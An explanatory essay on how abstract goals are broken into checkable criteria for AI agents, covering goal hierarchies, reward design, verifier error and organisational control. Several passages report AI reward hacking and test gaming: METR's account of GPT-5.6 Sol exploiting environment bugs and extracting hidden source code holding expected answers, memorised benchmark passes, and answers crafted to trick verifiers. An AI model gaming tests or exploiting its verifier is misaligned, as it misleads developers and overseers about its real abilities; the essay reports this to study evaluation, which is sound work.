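# Measurable and abstract goals in agent design: how a goal that cannot be measured is broken into parts that can be checked

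## Goals, sub-goals and goal hierarchies

A goal hierarchy arranges goals so that an agent pursues each lower goal for the sake of one above it. Goals near the bottom, such as "the flight costs less than 400 dollars", can be tested directly. Goals higher up, such as "give good advice", have no direct test, and people usually judge them by the goals underneath. Software engineers draw such hierarchies when they work out what a new system has to do, and psychologists use them to describe what people want. Developers of AI systems need them to decide what to train a system to do and to judge afterwards whether it has done it.

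### Agents and what it means to give them a goal

The word "agent" has a broad sense and a narrow one. The broad sense comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for before anyone builds it. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), van Lamsweerde defines an agent as any part of a system that has a choice of behaviour, whether it is a person, a device or a program. On a railway, the passengers, on-board controllers and station computers are all agents in this sense. Current writing on AI uses the narrow sense. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international review, describes AI agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to carry out real-world tasks.

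Van Lamsweerde defines a goal as an objective that the system should achieve. "The room should be quiet" sets a goal, which remains the goal even when the room is noisy, whereas "the room is quiet" is a claim about the world that can be true or false.

A goal also differs from the work done to reach it. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025), a design for supervising several AI agents at once, defines a goal as the desired state and a task as the sequence of actions that might produce it. For example, holding a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under 400 dollars is a goal, while searching for flights, applying a coupon and checking out are tasks. Two agents can reach the same goal through quite different tasks, and a test of the goal checks only the final state.

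*Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) describes the pursuit of a goal as a feedback loop with four parts: a reading of the present state, a representation of the desired state, a comparison of the two, and an action that reduces the difference. A thermostat has all four, so it is a simple example of what a designer has to supply to give an agent a goal. For an AI agent built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text), the designer can put the desired state into a written instruction, shape the agent's behaviour by training, or do both.

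A thermostat can compare two temperatures, but an agent told to arrange something restful has no measurement of restfulness to compare with its goal. Muraven suggests that for more abstract goals the feedback probably has to come from several signs at once. An agent checking whether it was making a positive change in the world might look at other people's reactions, changes in its surroundings and how demanding the activity felt. Somebody has to choose these signs, and none of them is the goal itself.

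### Going down with "how?", going up with "why?"

Designers build a goal hierarchy by asking two questions about each goal. The answers to "how?" are its sub-goals, and the answer to "why?" is its parent goal, the one directly above it. "Parent" and "sub-goal" are relative terms, since most goals are sub-goals of the goal above them and parents of the goals below. Replacing a goal with a set of sub-goals meant to stand for it is called decomposition, or "refinement" in requirements engineering.

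Van Lamsweerde recommends asking both why a goal is needed and how it can be met, and warns against the common belief that goals are worked out only from the top down. His main example is a train control system for the San Francisco Bay Area. The original document included the goal that a train should never get so close to the one ahead that it would hit it if the train ahead stopped suddenly. Asking why this is needed leads to the parent goal of avoiding collisions, while asking how to meet it leads to three more concrete sub-goals, which van Lamsweerde breaks down further.

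Asking "why?" can also expose a missing sub-goal. The same document required that trains should not enter a closed gate. The reason is that a train must not run onto a switch (a movable section of track) set in the wrong position. Keeping trains out of closed gates prevents this only if the gate is closed whenever the switch is wrong, so that has to be a second sub-goal. Someone found it only after going up a level to the purpose of the first sub-goal, then back down to what else that purpose required. A person who reads only the lowest-level goals in a hierarchy is unlikely to notice that one is missing.

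A designer could keep dividing a goal into sub-goals forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. Van Lamsweerde stops dividing a sub-goal when a single agent can take responsibility for it. Someone who wants to check an agent's work stops instead at a criterion, which is a single statement that a person or a program can check. For example, "Find a pleasant hotel" is a suitable assignment for one agent, but it doesn't include a test for whether a hotel is pleasant.

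Psychologists describe human goals in the same way, with concrete goals at the bottom and abstract ones at the top. Höchli, Brügger and Messner (2018), in *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit*, put "do 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon" below "be in good physical shape", and that below "be healthy". Another psychology paper, *Using a Goal Theoretical Perspective to Reduce Negative and Promote Positive Spillover*, adds that it is easy to determine whether the low goals have been achieved, while the high ones may be closer to what people ultimately want. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, proposes modelling artificial agents on this human goal hierarchy.

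A person who does push-ups to be healthy knows both the goal and the sub-goal, and can stop when the push-ups start to hurt. When a designer gives sub-goals to an agent, the designer may not give it the overall goal they serve.

### A restful holiday

Suppose a traveller asks a travel assistant, an AI agent that can search for and book flights and hotels, for a restful holiday. "Restful" has no test. The designer of the assistant asks how a holiday gets to be restful, and settles on four criteria:

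- the total cost is at most 2,000 euros;
- the journey involves no change of flights;
- the hotel room is rated quiet;
- the traveller can cancel free of charge.

A program can check all four criteria. It adds up the prices, counts the flights in each direction, looks up the room's rating on the booking site and reads the cancellation terms. In the hierarchy, "a restful holiday" is the parent goal, and the four criteria are side by side below it. Asking why each goal matters can add more levels. The traveller probably wants a quiet room in order to sleep well, and "sleep well" would fit between the two levels. The holiday may need to be restful because the traveller has had an exhausting year, in which case "restful" is a sub-goal too.

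Tracing each criterion up to the goal it serves shows that the criteria relate to rest in different ways. A quiet room plainly helps the traveller rest. Free cancellation reduces worry, but only for a traveller who would otherwise worry about the booking. The budget may have little to do with rest. It may be there because the traveller has only 2,000 euros, in which case its parent goal is something else, such as staying out of debt.

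Anyone who breaks an abstract goal into checkable parts faces two questions. In this hierarchy, they are what makes these four parts the right ones and what we know when all four pass.

The first question concerns the choice of criteria, before any holiday is booked. The list leaves out the length of the journey, the weather, and whether the traveller prefers to rest on a beach or a mountain path. Asking "why?" helps here, as it did with the trains. Once "sleep well" is written down, the lack of a criterion ruling out a flight at five in the morning looks like an omission. The second question concerns the verdict. An itinerary that passes all four criteria is cheap enough, direct, rated quiet and cancellable, but the claim that it is restful needs a further reason linking those properties to rest.

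Real travellers rarely write the criteria themselves. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 300,000 requests made over one month to a planning service run by the travel company Trip.com. Only 22.4% of users ticked a detailed list of constraints, while 39.3% gave little more than a destination and a duration, and 38.3% wrote a request in their own words. Most users therefore leave many of the lowest-level sub-goals unstated, and the service has to fill them in.

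The agent can fill in part of the hierarchy itself. In Zhou's design, a language model turns the traveller's request into a hierarchy with flight, hotel and itinerary as its top-level goals, and gives each goal a condition that a machine can check. The traveller, who is best placed to judge whether the hierarchy is complete, can see and edit it before any agent starts work. However, Zhou had not yet tested the design with users, and a traveller may approve a list without noticing what is missing.

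### Reward, and where it comes from

A designer can use the criteria to check finished work and to train the agent.

One way to train a program is to show it examples of the right answer, which works when people can produce them. For some tasks people cannot, or can do so only with difficulty, but they can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* gives master-level chess and the control of a national power grid as examples. Reinforcement learning suits such tasks. The agent makes an attempt and receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that behaviour with higher rewards becomes more likely.

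The method that Qu and colleagues used to train a travel planner shows the mechanics. For each request the model writes a group of itineraries, and an evaluator gives each one a reward *r*. The procedure then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

adjusted reward = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In the restful holiday example, the reward is the number of criteria an itinerary passes. Suppose four itineraries pass 4, 3, 3 and 2 criteria. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives adjusted rewards of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like the first and less likely to write plans like the last, and this effect becomes strong over many thousands of requests. The reward depends only on the four criteria, so training does not encourage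 any aspect of a restful holiday that they leave out.

Language-model agents have two common sources of reward besides people. One is an ordinary program, which applies fixed rules, costs little to run and gives the same answer every time. *VeriTrip* (2026), a set of test problems for agents that plan trips, uses such programs, though to measure agents rather than to reward them. The agent submits its itinerary as a structured data file, and the programs check whether the plan stays within budget and whether its times follow one another without gaps. They also check softer preferences, such as tastes in food, but *VeriTrip* reports those results as a separate figure.

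The other source is a second language model that acts as judge. It receives the request, the agent's answer and an instruction on what to look for, and returns a score or picks the better of two answers. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) uses such a judge because its test problems come from real users, who have unstated preferences and sometimes ask for things that cannot be done. A short program cannot cover these cases. The judge works from a rubric, a written set of criteria, so there is usually a hierarchy here too, but the criteria can contain words like "diverse" or "suitable", which the judge has to interpret.

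Researchers can measure how well a judge interprets them, and the results for travel plans are modest. Qu and colleagues showed 203 travel experts 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. Both plans in a pair had already passed basic checks, such as opening hours and the order of events, so the experts were judging only quality. Any two experts agreed about 72% of the time. Five language models, asked to pick the better plan of each pair, agreed with the experts' majority in 54% to 60% of cases, where chance would give 50%. When the models scored each plan separately, they often gave both the same score, and their agreement fell to between 43% and 52% if ties count as mistakes. The evaluator that Qu and colleagues built, which combines rules with a language model and takes its weights from the experts' choices, reached 61% at best. The low figures are due partly to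 the automated judges and partly to the goal itself, since the experts did not agree very well either.

Qu and colleagues left the language model out of training and used only the part of the reward that rules can compute, because an agent under training might learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of writing better plans. The trained model still improved, and by more than the rules could measure. Before training, experts preferred the plans of a closed commercial model to those of the smaller open model at a rate of 0.70. After training, the rate was 0.48, statistically indistinguishable from a draw. They conclude that mastering the checkable part is a sufficient foundation for the rest.

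A single training run is not much evidence for that claim. The rules also cover much more than feasibility, including how tightly the plan packs each day and whether each day's sights are close together. Whoever wrote them had already considered what makes a trip good and written down some fairly good criteria.

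## What makes a goal measurable

Whether a goal is measurable depends on what the agent can check before it acts, as well as on how clearly the goal is worded. A travel assistant can look up a hotel room's quiet rating on the booking site, but it cannot check that the room is quiet. That would take someone in the room at night, perhaps with a sound meter, and by then the traveller has paid.

A measurable goal has an agreed test that shows, at acceptable cost and error, whether or how far an agent has achieved it. Four things have to be in place:

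- a test whose result the people relying on it accept;
- somebody or something able to run the test at a price they can pay;
- a time by which the test gives an answer;
- an error rate they can live with.

Whatever runs the test and returns the verdict is the verifier. It may be a program, a person or a language model.

### Measurable for whom, at what cost and when

A goal can be measurable for one observer and not for another. A hotel guest knows whether she slept well, but the assistant that booked the room finds out only if she tells it.

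Whether a goal is measurable also depends on the cost of measuring it. The Trip.com researchers could afford to have travel experts judge about 1,500 pairs of itineraries, but probably not every plan that a model writes during training. "Experts prefer this plan" is therefore a measurable goal for the final evaluation but not for the training run.

Timing matters because some test results come too late to use. Whether a flight lands on time is easy to check afterward, but an assistant choosing between flights has to use something available at booking, such as the airline's past record. A test that separated good systems from bad ones two years ago may also no longer do so.

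How much error people can tolerate depends on the consequences of a mistake. A hotel noise rating that is wrong one time in ten is probably good enough for choosing where to stay. Information about the ingredients in a meal that is wrong just as often would be useless to a traveller with a peanut allergy.

### Concrete, short-term and numerical goals

A goal can be concrete, short-term or numerical and still have no test for whether it has been met. Measurable goals often have all three properties, and people often treat "measurable" as another word for them.

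Suppose the traveller wants the hotel to delete its scan of her passport after she leaves. This goal is concrete, since a copy either remains on the hotel's computers or doesn't, but she has no way to check.

A goal is measurable if there is a test for whether it has been met. Short-term goals tend to be easier to test because the answer comes sooner, but a distant goal such as "pay off the mortgage by 2050" can still have a good test, and a near one such as "make a good impression at dinner tonight" can lack one. A measurable goal doesn't need to contain a number. For example, a program can check that "the traveller can change the date of her flight" by reading the terms of the ticket. Adding a number doesn't make a goal measurable either, so "make the holiday 20% more relaxing" can't be tested without a scale for relaxation.

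### Goals to achieve, maintain and optimise

Measurable goals differ in what an observer has to watch. In programming, an achievement goal is to reach some state, such as having a booked ticket, and a maintenance goal is to keep some state, such as staying within the budget. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) expresses both in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. If *p* is the desired condition, an achievement goal is ◇*p* ("*p* holds at some point") and a maintenance goal is □*p* ("*p* holds at every point").

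A single observation of *p* confirms ◇*p*, but no number of failures refutes it, because the agent might still succeed later. A single lapse refutes □*p*, but no period without one is long enough to confirm it.

A deadline solves both problems. "Book the ticket by Friday" can be settled on Friday night, and "stay within the budget until the flight home" can be settled when the plane leaves. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write the second kind as *p* U *q*, meaning that *p* holds until *q* becomes true. They also describe a more forgiving maintenance goal, □(¬*p* → ◇*p*), in which the agent waits for *p* to fail and then restores it. Without a time limit on each repair, this goal has no usable test, because the agent might still repair any outstanding fault.

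Their taxonomy also includes the query goal, where the agent aims to have a piece of information. In their notation, the agent achieves this goal by coming to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* is false. An agent that forms the wrong belief still meets the formal condition, so a designer who wants correct information needs a further test.

When a goal is to optimise a quantity, such as to spend as little as possible, the quantity is easy to measure, but no value of it counts as success. For this reason, Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, do not count optimisation as a goal in the narrow sense. To judge success, a designer has to add a criterion, such as a threshold or a comparison. A threshold turns "a cheap flight" into the achievement goal "a flight under 400 dollars". A comparison, such as "cheaper than every other flight the search found", depends on how thorough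 the search was.

The Trip.com planner's adjusted rewards are also relative. A positive reward shows only that an itinerary scored above its group's average, and the whole group may have been poor.

The distinction between goals and quantities is not sharp. Rolf and Asada also prove that one can rewrite any reward function as the distance between an outcome and a target, plus terms that depend only on the situation or only on the action. However, the resulting target need not be one the designer had in mind.

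### How an agent keeps track of its own success

An agent that pursues a goal also needs to know when to stop. One long-established design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, has beliefs about the world, desires (things it would like to bring about) and intentions (goals it has adopted, with plans for reaching them). *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) uses a robotic Mars rover as its example.

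They write an achievement goal as achieve(*k*, *S*, *F*), where *k* is the situation in which the goal applies, *S* is the success condition and *F* is the failure condition. A maintenance goal is maintain(*k*, *m*, *S*, *F*). Once *k* holds, the agent keeps *m* true until *S* or *F*. For example, the rover has to keep enough charge in its battery to drive back to base. If the charge falls too low, or the rover predicts that it will, the rover adopts an achievement goal such as recharging. For a maintenance goal, "success" means only that the goal has served its purpose and the agent can stop watching *m*.

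In both cases the agent relies on its beliefs. The rover drops the goal of measuring a rock when it believes it has done so. Harland and colleagues assume that such beliefs are generally true but can be wrong, so the rover, like any verifier, has an error rate when it checks its own work.

Most BDI systems treat a goal as either complete or incomplete. Harland and colleagues instead calculate a degree of completion, so that an agent with conflicting goals can, for instance, carry on with the one it has nearly finished. For each effect in the success condition, they compare the present value with the value at the start and the value required, then take a weighted average:

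completion = Σ *w* × (now − start) / (required − start), divided by Σ *w*

Suppose the rover has to survey a canyon. The success condition has two effects, a list of targets and a measurement of one target. Each starts at 0, has to reach 1, and has a weight of 1. When the rover has made the list but not begun the measurement, the survey is (1 + 0) / 2 = 50% complete. When it has also analysed 80% of the sample, the survey is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% complete. If the designer had given the list three times the weight of the measurement, the first figure would have been 75%. The percentage therefore depends on the designer's earlier judgement of how important each effect is.

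Harland and colleagues also offer a measure based on effort, which compares the resources used so far with the total the whole goal will need. They apply it to a larger goal, exploring a region, after the rover has measured a first rock but before it sets off for the canyon. If the remaining work takes the least possible drilling, memory and time, the rover has used 49.6% of what it needs, averaged over the three resources. If the work takes the most possible, the figure is 28.6%. One of the four effects in the goal's success condition holds at this point, so the formula for effects gives 25%.

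All three figures describe the same rover at the same moment. Harland and colleagues prefer to measure progress by effects, because an agent can use a lot of resources without achieving anything. Effects also have a weakness, because the success condition may change along the way. If the rover has to measure every target on its list and does not know in advance how long the list will be, finding more targets can lower the percentage even though the rover has not undone any work.

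### When the test is wrong

A verifier can pass work that does not achieve the goal (a false positive) or fail work that does (a false negative). People tend to expect few of these mistakes when the verifier is a program that runs fixed tests on code, since code either works or doesn't.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how often such tests go wrong in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers have used widely to compare models. Each problem comes from a real fault that someone has already fixed in an open-source project. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes two sets of tests the model cannot see. One set checks that the fault is gone, and the other that everything else still works.

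OpenAI itself had put the set together in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions, which left 500. For the audit, OpenAI took 138 of these that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138. OpenAI summarises these flaws as tests that reject correct solutions.

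In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a programmer who repairs the fault but calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three because the original programmer fixed all three at once.

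The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. About 82 problems were flawed, so at least 16% of the 500 are, and the true share depends on how many of the unaudited problems are also flawed. This selection also made the audit much better at finding false negatives (correct solutions that fail the tests) than false positives (wrong solutions that pass), because false positives would mostly be among the problems that o3 appeared to solve.

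OpenAI found a second fault, which is that models may pass because they have seen the problems before. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from memory. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter that the description does not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The code in such a case does repair the fault, so the verdict on "this fault is gone" is correct. But the pass is weak evidence for the higher-level goal that people care about, "this model can repair faults it has not seen before".

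OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to Neuronfeed, OpenAI has since also found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems.

People can also disagree about what should count as a pass. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses 228 software tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. From the results it estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

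In June, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated gives 71 hours, but it also leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and based this on other test scores and the long-term trend. (OpenAI had the right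 to review the post before publication. METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

The highest of the three estimates is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts at the same tasks. The tests ran as designed, but there was no agreement about which attempts should pass. Such agreement is the first of the four things that make a goal measurable.

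### Programs for some criteria, judges for others

In many tasks, a program can check only some of the parts. A designer can choose a verifier for each criterion separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. Each question has a rubric of about three criteria. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the verifier.

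Suppose a question asks what time a clock shows. The answer is ordinary text, which a simple program cannot read reliably, so a language model extracts the stated time and a program compares it with the correct time. For criteria that depend on meaning, such as whether an answer paraphrases a reference text, a language model judges the answer and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1.

The method depends on withholding some information. The extractor is not given the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of the one in the answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because a model that can work out the right answer from the image may give credit for something missing from the answer it is checking. Yu and colleagues also do not let the extractor reduce a complicated judgement to "true" and pass that to the program, because the program would then only confirm a language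 model's opinion.

The verifier was tested on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately defective ones. The program made little difference on ordinary answers, where the verdicts were right 95.0% of the time with it and 95.3% without it. Among the defective answers, it reduced false positives from 15.1% to 11.5% on those that reasoned at length without settling on a final answer, and from 21.2% to 18.0% on those written to trick the verifier. Accuracy on ordinary answers alone would not have shown this benefit. The reductions are modest, but they matter because training can repeatedly reinforce the same false positive.

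A check can still be wrong when its comparison is exact, because the program can only compare the value it receives from the extractor. On answers written to trick the verifier, the criteria sent to the program had a false positive rate of 21.4%, against 13.7% for those sent to the judge. The two groups contain different criteria, so these rates are not directly comparable.

Yu and colleagues then used the verifier for training. In the best of three training runs, the model's average score over 15 sets of test questions rose from 73.5 to 78.2. Ordinary training, which rewards only a checkable final answer, reached 76.4 to 77.4 on the same data, and the new method beat it by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The choice of verifiers explains only part of this difference, because the method also changed how the scores on the criteria are combined. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported whichever saved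 version of the model had the best average on the 15 test sets, which probably inflates both scores. They describe the rubrics as a bottleneck, since other language models write them and may leave out important intermediate steps.

### How much error training tolerates

A more accurate verifier usually costs more, so developers want to know how much accuracy they need. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained small language models on medical, legal and financial questions. They compared 12 language models as verifiers, each applying the question's rubric. They measured each verifier's accuracy by its agreement with three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which also marked the trained models' final answers.

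Verifiers that agreed more closely with the reference did not reliably train better models. Agreement was measured by F1 score, which is high only when a verifier has few false positives and few false negatives relative to the reference. On the full set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.33 before training. Training with a verifier whose F1 was 0.81 raised its score to 0.37, while training with one whose F1 was 0.71 raised it to 0.46. Gemma 4 26B, with an F1 of 0.74, raised it to 0.45. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about 45 cents with Gemma and 133 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over all three subjects, Gemma achieved 95% of the improvement from the best verifier in each comparison.

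The way the training uses rewards may be part of the explanation. Like the training of the Trip.com planner, it compares answers to the same question. If a verifier wrongly passes one criterion for every answer in a group, each reward rises by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the error. A mistake affects the model only when it changes how the answers compare with one another, and an overall agreement score does not distinguish these mistakes from harmless ones. Plesner and colleagues point out this limitation of the score, but they did not test which errors harm the model.

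Some of the errors did serious damage. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and another verifier, Qwen3 8B, both had an F1 of 0.76, but training with Gemma raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.16 to 0.34, while training with Qwen3 8B lowered it to 0.08. Training with the verifier that had the lowest agreement lowered the smallest model's score from 0.08 to 0.03, and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens (short pieces of text) to about one.

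The title also claims more than the experiments can support. Plesner and colleagues measured only disagreement with three other language models, not errors directly, and those three all agreed on just 81.5% of criteria in a sample. Two human experts found no mistakes in Claude's verdicts, which is reassuring, but they checked only 50. Plesner and colleagues did not train a model with any of the expensive verifiers, so we don't know whether that would have worked better. They also picked out Gemma after seeing the results, did not repeat the runs in a controlled way to measure the effect of chance, and trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

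They also did not test whether the models exploited the verifier's errors. In the legal and financial runs, the average answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, whichever verifier gave the rewards. The longer answers may have been more thorough, or the verifiers may have rewarded length itself.

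## What makes a goal abstract

An abstract goal has no agreed test of its own. Organisation theorists described such goals in the 1950s, in the form of official aims that did not help staff choose what to do. Software engineers described them in the 1990s, in the form of requirements that gave engineers no clear way to tell when they had succeeded.

### Non-operational goals and softgoals

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called a goal operational if people can compare possible actions by how well each would serve it, and non-operational if they can't. For instance, a government that wants to promote the general welfare cannot tell from that aim alone whether to build a road or a clinic. It first has to adopt more specific goals, such as shorter journeys or fewer deaths from infection, and compare the two by those. March and Simon were writing about the industrial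 world of the 1950s, but Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues found in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* that their concepts still resonate with researchers.

Banfield (1959), in *Ends and Means in Planning*, describes what can happen when nobody makes a goal operational. He and a colleague had studied the Chicago Housing Authority, a public body that built homes for people on low incomes. The law gave it objectives so general that Banfield considers them almost meaningless, and its five commissioners never asked themselves exactly what they were trying to accomplish. Sites had to pass a few technical checks, such as being large enough and having ground that could support tall buildings. The official goal could not guide the choice among the sites that passed, so the choice depended mostly on politics, including whether the local member of the city council would support the project.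 Banfield accepts that Chicago may be an extreme case.

The term "softgoal" comes from a framework that John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon proposed in 1992 for requirements such as security and ease of use. *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology* (Li, Horkoff and colleagues, including Mylopoulos, 2014) describes softgoals as goals with no clear-cut criterion for success. *Quantifying Non-Functional Requirements*, which builds on the 1992 framework, explains that engineers apply that framework by drawing a graph with an abstract requirement at the root and more concrete requirements below it. They then add design decisions that might meet these requirements, and arguments for or against each goal and each step of the decomposition.

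The framework was meant for the qualities of a system, but Li and colleagues concluded that most early requirements are soft, including those about what the system does. For example, the definite-sounding requirement "Upon request, the system shall schedule a meeting" leaves open whether people can ask for a meeting at the weekend, whether the system should notify the participants, and what should happen in a power cut.

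Engineers speak of "satisficing" a softgoal instead of satisfying it. Simon used the word for choosing a course of action that is good enough rather than the best one. A traveller who books the first hotel she finds under 100 euros satisfices in Simon's sense, and her test is clear. For a softgoal, the evidence also has to be good enough. Engineers consider the goal satisficed when they have enough evidence that the design meets it and little evidence that it doesn't. Two engineers can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether the goal is satisficed, and any rule that uses such judgments to assess higher-level goals has the same problem.

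A goal is non-operational if people cannot tell which actions serve it, and soft if there is no clear line between success and failure. Many goals are both.

A goal can have a measurable threshold and still give little help in choosing an action. Hofstede (1980), in *Management Control of Public and Not-for-Profit Activities*, gives the example of people who all want to reduce unemployment but disagree about whether a proposed activity would lower it, raise it or leave it unchanged. Official figures can show whether unemployment has fallen below 5%, but not which programme would achieve this in advance of trying it.

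A soft goal can also help in choosing between options. There is no clear point at which a holiday becomes restful, but a traveller can tell that a quiet room is probably more restful than one above a nightclub.

A goal with a clear line between success and failure can still be abstract for the person who has to judge it. The deletion of the passport scan is such a goal for the traveller.

### Five reasons why a goal has no test

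Whether more effort can produce a test depends on why the goal lacks one.

Some goals have no test because their terms are vague. Li and colleagues take an example from a collection of real software requirements, in which a product has to return the results of a file search "in an acceptable time". They treat this as a requirement about a quality, processing time, which has a value for every search. The value has to fall within a certain region:

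processing time (file search): acceptable

The engineer then replaces the vague region with one that a program can check:

processing time (file search): ≤ 8 seconds

This kind of vagueness can usually be removed with work, much of which is asking the client questions. Li and colleagues applied their method to 370 requirements from 15 projects and concluded that it could clarify them adequately, although they were assessing their own method. A precise figure can still be wrong, for example if the client chose eight seconds without much thought.

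The client also has to say what must not be lost while pursuing the goal. Banfield separates the things people actively seek from the things they already have and would be sorry to lose. His example is a man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. The man achieved a measurable goal, "no rats in the cellar", but lost his house.

A goal can be measurable but unrealistic. If a website must be available 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, the requirement is easy to test, but a single power failure can break it. Li and colleagues suggest asking the client how many exceptions are tolerable. Requiring the site to be available 99.5% of the time, for example, allows about 44 hours of downtime a year.

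A second reason a goal may be abstract is that its result comes too late to guide the decision. Suppose city planners want a district to have enough schools in ten years. They will be able to count the pupils and school places then, but they have to decide now what to build. More effort might improve their forecast, but it would not let them measure the result before deciding. Banfield warns that even population forecasts had recently proved unreliable.

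Past results can help when people repeat an activity. Hofstede observes that budget systems never work well in their first year but may start to do so after four or five cycles. People who run a one-off programme may learn how they should have done it, but only when it is over.

The person judging a goal may also be unable to observe the result. A police officer wants a witness to tell everything she remembers, but only the witness can compare her account with her memory. The officer can rephrase a question or check her account against other people's, but neither will reveal that she has left out something nobody else saw. Effort helps more when the obstacle is distance or cost, as with checking the noise in a hotel room.

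A fourth reason is that success may depend on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company replaces the manager of a failing project and the results improve. Hofstede points out that the improvement may be a delayed effect of something the previous manager started. The company can measure the results precisely and still not know whether the replacement helped, because it cannot see how the project would have gone under the previous manager.

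A company with many similar projects could replace the managers of some, chosen at random, and compare those projects with the rest. This would show whether replacing managers helps on average, which may be enough to set a policy, but not whether it helped any particular project.

The last reason is that people may disagree about what the goal means. In Hofstede's example of a prison, the director may want maximum security, the psychiatric staff may want the best chance of rehabilitation, and the higher authorities may want the lowest cost. All of them could say they want a well-run prison, and each could define the phrase precisely, but their definitions would differ.

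Trying to be precise can make such a disagreement worse. Banfield argues that organisations need vague, high-sounding aims to unite their members, and that spelling them out makes them controversial. The Chicago authority wanted to build as much housing as possible for people on low incomes and to avoid spreading racial segregation. These aims conflicted, and nobody had decided which came first. Banfield was certain that trying to define its aims on race would have destroyed the authority at once, but it never tried, so his prediction remains untested.

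People can also agree about what a goal means but react differently to the result. Li and colleagues give the example of an interface that has to be "appealing", where some users may like the result and others may not. They propose treating the level of agreement among observers as a quantity. A client could require that 80% of users find the interface appealing, which could be checked with a survey. A survey of the prison's staff could show how many of them put security first, but not whether security should come first.

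### How organisations manage without a test

Organisations have to run prisons, schools and armies whether or not they can measure the results. Hofstede, a social psychologist, asked how managers can control such activities. He sorts activities by whether their objectives are clear, whether anyone can measure their outputs, whether managers know the effects of intervening, and whether the activity repeats. The answers lead to six types of control:

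| Objectives | Outputs | Effects of intervening | Repeats? | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Measurable | Known | Yes | Routine |
| Clear | Measurable | Known | No | Expert |
| Clear | Measurable | Unknown | Yes | Trial and error |
| Clear | Measurable | Unknown | No | Intuitive |
| Clear | Not measurable, even indirectly | Any | Either | Judgmental |
| Ambiguous | Any | Any | Either | Political |

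The scheme comes from an essay based on examples and earlier theory, so it is more useful for telling problems apart than for estimating how often each one occurs. It also shows where the thermostat's feedback loop is no longer a good model of pursuing a goal. Hofstede argues that this model applies fully only to routine control, and not at all when objectives are ambiguous or outputs can't be measured. People often use it in those cases anyway because it is so attractive.

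When an output can't be measured directly, Hofstede recommends looking for a proxy, an indirect measure that the people involved can accept. One of his examples is a Dutch social welfare organisation that wanted to contribute to the well-being of a whole population. It could count its clients and measure the average time it spent on each one, but these figures are meaningful only if clients are grouped by how much time they need to receive an acceptable level of help. Otherwise, an office could improve its figures by taking only the easiest cases.

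Some activities have no acceptable proxy. Hofstede lists an army in peacetime and a ministry of education among the activities whose outputs are hard to quantify. Managers can measure inputs such as money and staff, but they have to judge the outputs, and that judgement depends partly on who has the power to make it.

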